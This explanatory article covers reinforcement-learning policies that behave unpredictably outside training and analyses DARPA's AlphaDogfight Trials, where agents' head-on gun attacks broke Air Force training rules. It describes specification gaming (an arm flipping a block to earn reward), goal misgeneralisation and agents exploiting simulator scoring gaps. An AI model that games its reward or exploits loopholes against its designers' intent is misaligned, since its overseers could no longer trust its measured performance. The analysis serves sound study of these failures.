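# Reinforcement-learning policies that behave unpredictably outside training: evidence from military and other high-stakes simulations

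## How a policy is learned, and four ways it can be unpredictable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called its policy, and is usually a neural network that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Most machine learning starts from examples labelled with the right answer, but reinforcement learning uses only the score, so the agent can learn behaviour that nobody demonstrated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that range from Go and poker to data centres and the control of plasma in fusion reactors.

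Trial and error in a real aircraft would be disastrous, so training usually happens in a simulator. Anyone who then uses the policy has to judge how well its behaviour in the simulator predicts its behaviour elsewhere. The best-documented military case is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated dogfights that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in 2019 and 2020. A simplified version of those fights, in which one aircraft pursues another, can show how training works.

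### The training loop

At each step the simulator gives the agent a state, which consists of the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. The policy turns that state into an action, which sets the throttle and the control surfaces. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In the pursuit game the reward might be one point for every step in which the opponent is inside the weapons engagement zone (the region ahead of the aircraft where the simulator counts its gun as hitting) and zero otherwise. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry to the contest, in which the flying policies repeated this exchange 50 times per simulated second.

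Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, and usually discounts later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more distant rewards count. Pope and colleagues set it to 0.99, but at 50 steps a second, a point earned one second from now counts for about 0.61 of a point, one earned after five seconds for 0.08, and one earned after ten seconds for less than 0.01.

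At first the agent flies more or less at random. The training program stores each step (state, action, reward, next state) and uses the record to adjust the network's weights. In soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Pope and colleagues used, a second network called the critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. Its target is the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state. Over many updates, the estimates therefore rise for the turns that set up a good shot, as well as for the shot itself. The program then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, and adds a bonus for variety so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. This takes many repetitions. The team's flying policies needed up to a month to reach their best performance, on a machine that could run 21 copies of the simulation at once.

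Engineers typically freeze the weights when training ends. The policy is then a fixed function, so later bad results do not change it. It may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) writes these as a = π(s) and π(a|s), respectively.

### Shaped rewards, self-play and changed conditions

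An untrained agent in the pursuit game flies at random and almost never brings its opponent into the narrow cone ahead of its nose, so it would collect no reward and learn nothing. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designers add rewards for intermediate behaviour. Pope and colleagues, among other things, rewarded their agents for pointing at the opponent and penalised them for flying too low. DeMay, White and colleagues, who built the contest's simulator at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that shaping often rewards behaviour the designers did not intend. It also limits the search for the best policy, because the developer has already decided part of the solution. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues add in *Specification gaming* (2020) that shaping can change which policy is optimal unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this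 means that each position has a fixed score and the agent earns the change in score, so it gains nothing by flying in a circle back to the same position.

The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current or earlier copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues kept a store of frozen past agents and trained the newest agent against them, using the stronger ones more often. When the newest agent won often enough, they added a copy of it to the store. The opponents therefore get harder as the agent improves. Self-play cannot supply opponents that are unrelated to the agent, and Pope and colleagues added thirty other opponents to training.

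However varied the training, it covers some range of starting positions, opponents and physical conditions, each with some frequency. Distribution shift is a difference between that range and the situations the policy meets afterwards. A new opponent is a shift, and so is a heavier aircraft or a noisy sensor. (The contest's simulator reported every position without sensor noise.)

### Four senses of "unpredictable"

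Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do. On their account the problem covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, since what matters is whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome at the time of deployment. That is a sensible umbrella, but at least four different things fit under it, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another:

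- Surprise: the policy does well by its reward, but people did not foresee how. The pursuing aircraft wins with a manoeuvre that no instructor teaches.
- Shift: behaviour changes when conditions do. The aircraft flies well against the opponents it trained with and oddly against a new one.
- Sensitivity: a tiny numerical difference changes the outcome. Two fights start from positions that agree to several decimal places, and one ends in a win and the other in a loss.
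- Exploitability: an opponent can find inputs that make the policy fail, and can produce them on purpose.

A surprising action can still be a good one. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. It was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, although players learn to use that move only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind, whose account Dharna and colleagues reprint, recalls that onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game, and Silver says it is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. So surprise depends on who is watching and how much they have already seen. The method also produces surprises, because a search that keeps whatever scores well, regardless of precedent, will sometimes keep options that people had overlooked or ruled out.

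Go, however, is an easy case because the computer uses the real game's rules and winning is the only goal. A simulated dogfight only approximates a real one, and its score captures only part of what pilots and commanders care about. A surprising tactic in the simulation may be a discovery, or it may result from something the simulator or the score leaves out. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and cheating on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two apart. Someone therefore has to examine whether the tactic serves the purpose of the task.

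An observer who could not guess AlphaGo's next move could still have made a sensible prediction about who would win. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes forecasting a system's full behaviour from forecasting whether the result will be good and safe, and argues that the latter is usually the practical aim. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an expected performance of 62.5 per cent. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger who knows this can avoid travelling in those conditions. Others fail in no simple pattern, and the average performance cannot be used to tell them from the more predictable systems.

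After a shift, a policy may no longer get good results, and a high training score cannot rule this out. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Two sets of network weights can perform equally well on everything in training and still differ on new inputs. Which set a training run produces depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and on chance factors such as the random starting weights. Behaviour after a shift is not always erratic, however. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their maze-running agents' choices among unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent and partly predictable from the agents' training history.

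People tend to overlook sensitivity as a form of unpredictability because a frozen, deterministic policy always produces the same output for the same input. That consistency helps a user predict the output only if the user knows both the rule and the input, and in practice neither is fully known. Engineers can read the rules of an autopilot, which is also deterministic. But each of the flying policies that Pope and colleagues trained is a network with a hidden layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, and its weights contain no readable rule for when to break off an attack. The way to learn what the policy does in a given state is to run it in that state, and there are far too many states to test them all.

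Small differences in the input can also make a policy's behavior unpredictable. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) used a deterministic simulator to test a deterministic policy that makes a two-legged figure walk. When they changed the starting angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees, the runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. To measure the effect more generally, they used the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is the average exponential rate at which a small gap between two trajectories grows. After time t, the gap has been multiplied by roughly e^(λt). The trajectories come back together if λ is negative, while a positive λ means chaos if the system's motion stays within bounds.

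Young and Pugeault tested three leading algorithms on seven tasks. On the four harder tasks, which involved walking and running figures, λ was positive for all three algorithms. On the three simpler tasks, two of the algorithms gave stable control and the third, Dreamer V3, was mildly chaotic. With a controller that did nothing, λ was zero, so the chaos came from the policies and not from the bodies they were moving. Some of these policies scored well on average, so a policy can have a good and steady score even when nobody can forecast its motion from an imperfect measurement. Young and Pugeault reduced the effect by penalising divergence during training, so it is not a fixed property of learned control.

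Pope and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident when they moved their dogfighting agent to a different type of graphics processor. Identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The difference compounded 50 times a second and was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss. A gap that doubled every second would grow a millionfold in 20 seconds, and a fight could last 300 seconds. The team suspected that the processors round numbers differently but did not confirm it. Its fix was to train the policies on states cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two.

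Exploitability means that an opponent can cause the small difference deliberately. Young and Pugeault summarise earlier attacks on trained policies. The first added a little calculated noise to every observation, which reduced performance. Later attacks did similar damage with less effort, for instance by interfering only when the gap between the best and the worst action was large. In a pursuit game, the opponent can change what the policy observes without access to its sensors, because the observations include the opponent's flight path. Pope and colleagues give the example of an opponent that repeatedly drives the agent below the minimum altitude, which counts as a loss. They would take this as a sign that the agent needs better low-altitude tactics. A high win rate against ordinary opponents is weak protection, since an attacker needs only one weakness and has a strong incentive to look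 for one.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Two further terms describe how a competent policy comes to do the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down. The pursuit game with one point per step has a similar flaw. If a fight ends when the opponent is destroyed, a policy could earn more by staying at the edge of gun range, where hits do little damage, than by winning quickly.

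Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose that in every training fight the opponent starts to the north and flees north. "Chase the opponent" and "fly north fast" then earn the same reward. If the opponent later starts to the south, a policy that learned the second rule will still skilfully fly north. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which an agent learned to go to a coin's usual location and still went there after the coin had moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a situation as distinguishing if the true goal and its proxy differ in it by more than some margin. The dangerous shift is from training where distinguishing situations are very rare to deployment where they are the norm.

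Shah and colleagues apply the term only when the policy is still capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour there fits some other goal. If a faulty instrument feeds the aircraft an inverted horizon and it spirals into the ground, the policy has lost its competence and the term does not apply. The behaviour only has to look like good performance of a different task, and the network need not contain anything like a wish. Competence can make the outcome worse, as in one of their experiments, where an agent that kept following a misleading partner scored lower than random movement usually would have.

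In practice, the two can be distinguished by looking at the reward. A policy that games its specification scores high while it misbehaves, so more training entrenches the behaviour, and a better algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would have missed. The fix is to change the specification. A policy that has misgeneralised would score badly in the new conditions if its reward were still being measured, and the fix is to include such conditions in training. However, Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which blurs the distinction. On that reading, a designer who only ever placed the opponent to the north also misspecified the task.

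## The AlphaDogfight Trials: what the agents did and which convention they broke

Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot who ran the trials for DARPA, wanted to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated fight (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The trials were preparation for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), in which software would handle the dogfight while the pilot on board supervised several aircraft. DARPA started with dogfighting because it is a "closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn well, its official Tim Grayson said in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. He thought machines were still a long way from handling battle management. According to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA also wanted to find out whether firms other than the usual defence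 contractors would take part, and whether a competition would speed up the work. It offered no prize money.

### Eight teams and their practice opponents

DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, to a four-person firm. Heron, the winner, had 30 employees, according to The War Zone's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*.

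The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) supplied the simulator and practice opponents. The simplest opponent DeMay and colleagues describe, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes of height and speed at set times. BUD FSM identified the state of the fight and gave a scripted response, simulating a novice pilot. AlphaMav0, which APL trained by self-play, simulated an expert. APL gave the teams its opponents to train against before the first event and kept updating them, so a good score against them showed little about how an agent would perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

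| Date | Event | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2019 | Trial 1, at APL | APL's agents |
| 28 January 2020 | Trial 2, at APL | APL's agents |
| 18 May 2020 | Trial 2.5, online | The other teams' agents |
| 18–20 August 2020 | Trial 3, online | APL's agents, then the other teams' agents, then a human pilot |

(DARPA's own announcement puts the first trial in October 2019, but APL, which hosted it, gives November.)

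At the first trial the agents struggled just to fly. By the second, Javorsek told Aviation Week, pilots thought the agents' flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres. The agents took longer to learn defence. Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, Falco, said that in the earlier trials the company's agents hit the hard deck (the minimum altitude) in almost half of defensive situations. Heron spent its preparation for the finals on getting that number to zero.

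Heron trained Falco for a total of about five weeks, on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Bell credits this variety for Falco's ability to beat every opponent. He attributes its accurate shooting partly to its adjusting its controls only about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so fifty times. Falco therefore had to choose a path that would keep the opponent in its sights for the next three seconds, so it flew more smoothly.

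### The finals

Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that each team fought five of APL's agents on the first day of the finals. On the second day, every team fought every other team in matches of 20 fights, some of which began with one side at an advantage. The top four teams advanced to a knockout on the third day, again in matches of 20 fights, but now from neutral positions. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, counted 213 kills by Heron against other agents and 16 losses over the whole event.

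Falco won most of these fights by turning towards its opponent at once, flying straight at it with the gun on target, and breaking off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. DeMay and colleagues likewise attributed Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

The simulated gun had no trigger and no bullets. An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was in its weapons engagement zone, which ran from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and about one degree to either side of where the aircraft's nose pointed. At 3,000 feet, one degree is about 52 feet sideways, so the aiming had to be precise, and two aircraft closing head-on have very little time to do it.

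Lockheed's agent also attacked this way. Bell recalls that in many of Heron's fights with Lockheed, both aircraft had their noses on each other and both were doing damage. Heron came out ahead because Lockheed's aim slipped out of the cone for fractions of a second while Heron's stayed in. In a separate match, Lockheed's agent also won 5 to 0, against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Pope and colleagues report that it took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes.

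Two companies, working separately and with different training methods, developed much the same head-on attack, so the tactic is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. This is weaker evidence that the tactic is good, because both agents learned in the same simulator with the same rule for counting damage.

### Five fights with Banger

Heron's opponent in the last event was an F-16 pilot known publicly only by his call sign, Banger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard and a recent graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. For the match, he wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a chair with replica controls.

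Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate and commentator on the broadcast, had expected "a really close fight", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). Falco won the first four fights in the opening passes, and the whole match lasted about ten minutes. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a serving Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent over the five fights and none by the pilot.

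Before the fifth fight, Banger said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working and that he was losing most of his "life" in the first turn. So he manoeuvred hard out of the plane of the fight, pulled turns of up to 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and drew the agent down towards the hard deck, the minimum altitude. Bell thought he was trying to exploit the old tendency of Heron's agents to fly into it. This seemed to work for a while, because Falco could not get its nose low enough to shoot. Then Falco got behind him and won the fight from just inside 3,000 feet.

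That last kill came from the tail, a position every instructor teaches, so Falco did not depend entirely on the head-on shot. The fight was also a small test of behaviour under changed conditions, because Banger changed his tactics to suit what he had seen, while Heron's policy was frozen during the event. The agent coped, but Banger had only one attempt at this, and we don't know whether he would have found a weakness with many more.

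By then the head-on attack no longer surprised anyone, unlike AlphaGo's Move 37. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and knew how the agent was likely to open, but this was not much help because he could not counter the attack. Mock had also seen Falco's habits and still misjudged how one-sided the match would be.

### The Air Force's training rules

The Air Force had a written rule against Heron's game plan, so the Center for Public Integrity cannot be quite right in calling it unimaginable for human pilots.

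The rules in force at the time are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), an instruction dated 8 July 2020, six weeks before the finals. Three of them bear on Falco's tactic:

- Aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart while manoeuvring against each other. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, and in training with bombers, tankers and transports.
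- A pilot must stop any gun attack that exceeds 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the attacker's position measured from the target's tail: 0 degrees is directly behind and 180 is directly in front. The rule therefore closes off a sector reaching 45 degrees to either side of the target's nose.
- Two aircraft that approach head-on must each pass to the right, unless doing so would make their paths cross.

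The same two numerical limits appear in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), which succeeded the July 2020 edition. The limits were almost certainly already in the 2020 edition when Banger flew, although its published copy includes amendments from June 2021. The summary of those amendments lists changes to the handling of cockpit video, guidance for gunships and some helicopters, and the radio calls that stop an exercise, but does not mention separation or gun attacks.

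Falco's usual attack clearly broke these rules. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every hit Falco scored from within 45 degrees of an opponent's nose fell inside the 9,000-foot limit. A pass at 100 feet is a fifth of the 500-foot minimum separation. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" the two limits. Separation is mutual, so Banger's simulated F-16 broke the 500-foot rule whenever Falco did.

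The agents broke a convention that nobody had given them, so it would be misleading to say that they disobeyed. The simulator had no protective bubble around each aircraft, and although the gun did no damage inside 500 feet, the scoring did not penalise a close pass. The simulator's hard deck was also lower than in training, at 1,000 feet above the ground. The Navy commander says that practice fights usually have one at 5,000 feet, to leave a margin for error.

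These are also rules for peacetime training, as the instruction's opening paragraph states, while rules of engagement govern combat. Banger said that in a real fight against a single enemy he "would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot". A simulated breach of a training rule is therefore poor evidence that a policy would break the law of war or ignore an order. It shows that the policy had not learned a restriction that any F-16 pilot would have followed without being told.

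Some of the dangers behind the training rules remain in wartime. The Navy bans gunshots from the front in training because two aircraft pointing at each other may well collide, which could also happen in combat. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. A commander could reasonably lift the 500-foot rule in war and still not want an aircraft to pass within 100 feet of its target.

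The rules may also have helped decide the match. Banger argued that following them builds habits. He was uncomfortable pulling his aircraft into a position where he might hit something, or taking a shot from the front, and the agent exploited that. The Navy commander makes a similar point about his own service, where pilots who are not allowed to practise the head-on shot do not develop the habit of using it in combat. He adds that practice fights often continue after both sides have fired, to give each pilot more training. Pilots pleased with their gun footage then discover in the debrief that the other aircraft had hit them first. An agent that always goes for the first shot has an advantage over people with those habits.

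If this is right, part of the 5 to 0 score reflects the disadvantage of following a convention. It is hard to say how much, because Banger did not get weeks in the simulator to practise frontal shots. The Navy commander doubts that practice would have closed the gap, because he considers the frontal shot a low-probability one for a human. At normal closing speeds, a pilot has about three seconds to track, judge and fire while also avoiding a collision.

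### What the result was worth

Nearly everyone who discussed the result, including the organisers, pointed out that the agent had perfect information about both aircraft. Mock, who called Falco's aim superhuman, also cautioned in Aviation Today (2020) that nobody has such information in a real theatre of war. DeMay and colleagues list it among the contest's unrealistic features. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, argued in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that it matters so much because the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the other aircraft is doing, from tiny changes in its attitude that hint at its next move. The agent did not have to work this out because the simulator supplied the information.

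APL had tried to make this fair by designing the headset's display to match the information the agents received, with gauges for range, closing speed, relative altitude and the target's aspect. But Banger had to find and read these gauges while flying, whereas Falco received the values directly as numbers.

Bell conceded that the headset was a poor substitute for looking around a real sky and put the pilot at a disadvantage. But it also spared Banger the physical strain of his manoeuvres. The Navy commander once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. In the fifth fight, Banger flew hard 9 g turns, his best tactic of the day, without that strain. In a real aircraft, those turns would have been far more punishing for him, but not for the agent.

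The contest was also limited to guns and one aircraft a side, and it used an unclassified, open-source model of the F-16. Five fights are very few for judging how much better the agent was.

The Navy commander accepted most of this and was impressed anyway. He thought the missing information and rules of engagement mattered, and he expected that giving an agent comparable data in a real aircraft would take some time. But he thought the agent had three real advantages. Its gunfire from the front was accurate. It managed its energy well, without wasting speed and height or underusing the aircraft's performance, a task that takes up part of even a proficient pilot's attention. It could also keep up hard turns indefinitely. The last two advantages depend little on the gun or the missing safety bubble, so they are the most likely to remain if the rules change. He was also fairly confident that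 an agent with the data already in his cockpit could take a valid missile shot faster than he could.

In Heron's answer about the aggression, Bell said that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to limiting its own risk, and that it would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill on the way into a neutral pass. That is sound play in a contest scored by wins. For an air force it would be ruinous if the other 49 per cent meant losing the aircraft, because it would lose almost one of its own for each one it shot down. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety, which might make pilots more comfortable with it, and he expected some give and take with them. He also said that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective. Both replies are fair, but an agent retrained to be more careful would be a different policy, and it would need new tests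 because the 5 to 0 record came from the original agent.

Banger came away trusting the agent's fine control of the aircraft and its ability to get kills, and said it would show a lack of integrity to claim otherwise. He imagined a future wingman that had learned his assumptions so well that it could predict what he would do 98 or 99 per cent of the time. The trials did not test whether he could predict the wingman, because no agent in them ever had a partner.

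Javorsek himself raised the most awkward doubt. He said Falco could have been latching onto "some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered, and that there had certainly been some peculiar behaviour in the fights. He also remarked that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed". Heron and the Navy commander did not fully answer this doubt in their replies. Heron could point to wins over every kind of opponent, but all of those opponents flew in the same simulator, and if it had a flaw, a policy that exploited the flaw would have beaten them all. Javorsek did not identify any artefact, so this remains a suspicion. Testing it would require a different simulator or a real aircraft.

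Official statements about the result became less guarded with time. Immediately after the finals, DARPA quoted Javorsek as saying that the agent had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". In September 2020 the Defense Secretary, Mark Esper, called it a resounding victory, but specified that the dogfights were virtual. The following March, Javorsek (2021) wrote in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, a set of slides for a defence-industry conference, that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". He also listed as "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. The trials are not evidence for that claim, though it may well be true, because Banger fought a program flying alone and no one in the contest flew with AI assistance.

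## Why the agents attacked head-on: the reward, the damage rule and the missing costs

Javorsek suspected that Falco had learned to exploit some quirk of the simulator. The published scoring rules favoured head-on attacks, because the simulated gun did the most damage at close range and nothing in the rules discouraged a near collision. Lockheed published the rewards it trained on, so its agent's behaviour can be traced to them fairly directly. The explanation for Falco is partly inference, because Heron has described its reward only loosely.

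### The gun rule and a single pass

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, a conference paper by Lockheed's team, give the rule. Each aircraft starts with a health of 1.0. It loses health whenever it is inside the two-degree cone of its opponent's gun, at a rate that depends on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

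The damage rate is zero beyond 3,000 feet, rises steadily to 1 as the distance shrinks to 500 feet, and drops to zero below that.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at a constant v feet per second, and one of them aims perfectly. They close through the 2,500 feet of gun range in 2500/v seconds. The damage rate averages one half over that distance, so the aircraft that aims perfectly deals 1250/v damage in the pass. An attacker that stays a fixed distance behind its target does damage at a constant rate.

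| Attack, with perfect aim | Damage dealt | Time in gun range | Can the target shoot back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, closing at 1,000 ft per second | 1.25 (more than enough to destroy) | up to 2.5 s | Yes |
| Head-on, closing at 1,500 ft per second | 0.83 | 1.7 s | Yes |
| 2,000 ft behind the target | 0.4 per second | 2.5 s to destroy | No |
| 1,000 ft behind the target | 0.8 per second | 1.25 s to destroy | No |

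A single pass can destroy the target if the closing speed is below 1,250 feet per second. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the aircraft in the human match exceeded 500 miles per hour. Two aircraft at that speed close at about 1,470 feet per second, so a perfect pass removes 0.85 of the target's health. This fits Banger's remark that he was losing most of his "life" in the first turn.

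Perfect aim is a generous assumption because the cone is narrowest where the damage is greatest. At 500 feet, it extends less than nine feet to either side of its centre line. An agent that keeps its target in the cone for only part of the pass does correspondingly less damage.

The table also shows why instructors teach pilots to get behind an opponent, where they can do damage without taking any. But a competent opponent will spend the whole fight preventing this, whereas two aircraft that start on even terms can often point at each other within seconds. A head-on pass can therefore do most of the damage needed for a kill almost immediately.

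Under the rule, an agent that breaks off early also gives up a lot of damage. The last 300 feet of gun range, from 800 feet down to 500, are 12 per cent of the distance but yield 23 per cent of the damage. Pope and colleagues report that in the final against Heron, Lockheed's agent stopped attacking inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's kept coming. If both aim perfectly and close at 1,100 feet per second, Lockheed's agent removes 0.88 of its opponent's health before it breaks off. Heron's agent removes all of Lockheed's by about 655 feet and wins with 0.12 of its own left. Most of the actual fights in the final went much like this, with Lockheed's agent losing in the first exchange and Heron's surviving with very little health.

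Bell attributed Heron's success in these exchanges to steadier aim. Lockheed's figures suggest that distance mattered at least as much, because its agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's but from farther away on average, so each did less damage. When Lockheed's agent survived the first exchange, it usually gained a commanding position. Heron's tactic therefore had a disadvantage even inside the simulator, but it worked because the first exchange so often ended the fight.

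The same arithmetic explains the very close passes. An aircraft that keeps its gun on a head-on target down to 500 feet, at a closing speed of 1,470 feet per second, has a third of a second left before the two meet. Even an instant 9 g turn would move it less than 20 feet sideways in that time, although many passes were not exactly nose to nose, which leaves more room. To clear the target by the 500 feet that training rules require, it would have to turn away at roughly 2,700 feet, by which point the target would have lost about one per cent of its health. If both aircraft turned away in opposite directions, they could wait until about 1,900 feet, but each would still have lost only about a sixth of its health. With this 500-foot safety bubble in force, the head-on attack would have been nearly worthless, at least at these speeds.

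### What the scoring ignored

The simulator came with its own reward, which Pope and colleagues describe as the area under the curve of the opponent's damage over time, averaged over the 300 seconds that a fight can last. An agent that loses all its health gets zero.

Damage received therefore doesn't reduce an agent's reward unless it is fatal. An agent that wins with one per cent of its health left earns as much as one that was never hit. An agent that is destroyed loses whatever it would have earned but receives no further penalty, so it scores the same as in a draw where neither side hit the other. The reward also favours haste, because damage dealt early stays on the curve for longer. If the curve runs to the end of the 300 seconds, as the formula implies, a kill after 10 seconds is worth about 0.97 and a kill after 100 seconds about 0.67.

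At least one other finalist, Aurora, framed the problem similarly. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021), a set of workshop slides that covers Aurora's entry, gives the objective as "Enemy Health = 0". That objective leaves out the agent's own survival, although it is shorthand on a slide and Aurora trained its agents on handcrafted rewards.

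A missing penalty for being hit can't fully explain why the agents attacked head-on. Lockheed's rewards included such a penalty, and Bell told Sandboxx News that Falco gave equal weight to its own risk and to damage to its opponent. Suppose the score is damage dealt minus damage received. A head-on pass between equally accurate agents then scores zero on average. But if one aircraft keeps the other in its cone for 90 per cent of a pass at 1,500 feet per second, and the other does so for 60 per cent, the first deals 0.75 and receives 0.50. The more accurate agent gains from the exchange even with its own damage fully counted, and accuracy was Falco's main strength.

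The simulator more likely lacked a penalty for collisions. No published account states explicitly whether it could register one. According to Pope and colleagues, a fight ended when time ran out or when an aircraft lost all its health, either through gun damage or by going below the minimum altitude. They do not list collision, and Aviation Week reports that the simulation had no safety bubble. Most likely, two aircraft could fly through each other without consequence, so an agent trained in this simulator could not learn that a real collision would destroy both.

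*TempFuser* (2023), by contrast, describes F-16 dogfights in which an episode ends if the aircraft collide. Ending the episode differs from a penalty in that the agent loses only the rewards it would have collected afterwards. If the agent was likely to lose the fight, colliding could even give it a higher total reward, unless the designers also gave the collision a negative score.

The tactics an agent learns also depend on how the simulator models the gun. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the gun zone extends 3.5 kilometres, or about 11,500 feet. An aircraft anywhere inside the opponent's zone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each step of a hundredth of a second. After two steps, the chance is 96 per cent. Under that rule an agent has no reason to close to 500 feet, and two aircraft that approach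 nose to nose will probably destroy each other at long range. Both simulators use the same open-source flight model, JSBSim, but agents would learn quite different habits under their gun rules. A policy's preference for a close head-on attack is therefore weak evidence of what it would have learned with a realistic gun.

### Lockheed's three flying policies

Lockheed's agent had three flying policies and a fourth network, the policy selector, which chose between them ten times a second. Pope and colleagues built each flying policy's reward by adding up separate terms:

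| Term | Control zone | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being behind the opponent and pointing at it | Yes | No | No |
| Pointing at the opponent from any side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closing in when pursuing, not when pursued | Yes | No | No |
| Hitting the opponent | Yes | Yes, more at close range | Yes, the same at any range |
| Being hit (penalty) | Yes | Yes, more at close range | Yes, the same at any range |
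| Flying too low (penalty) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting too close (penalty) | Yes, at some angles | No | No |

The control-zone policy learned roughly what an instructor teaches. Retired fighter pilots helped design its reward, which encourages the aircraft to move into the area behind an opponent from which escape is almost impossible. The two shooter rewards ignore the angle from the opponent's tail, so a shot from the front is as good as one from behind. The team did this intentionally and writes that its reward encouraged the aggressive shooter to fire from the side and head-on. It also knew that the aggressive shooter often took the shots that did most damage but left it open to a counter-attack.

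Both finalists used the head-on attack, but Lockheed's agent is poor evidence that agents discover the tactic unprompted. Its designers had encouraged the attack, and they trained both of its shooters entirely from positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its gun zone. The agent does show that the tactic works under the simulator's rules.

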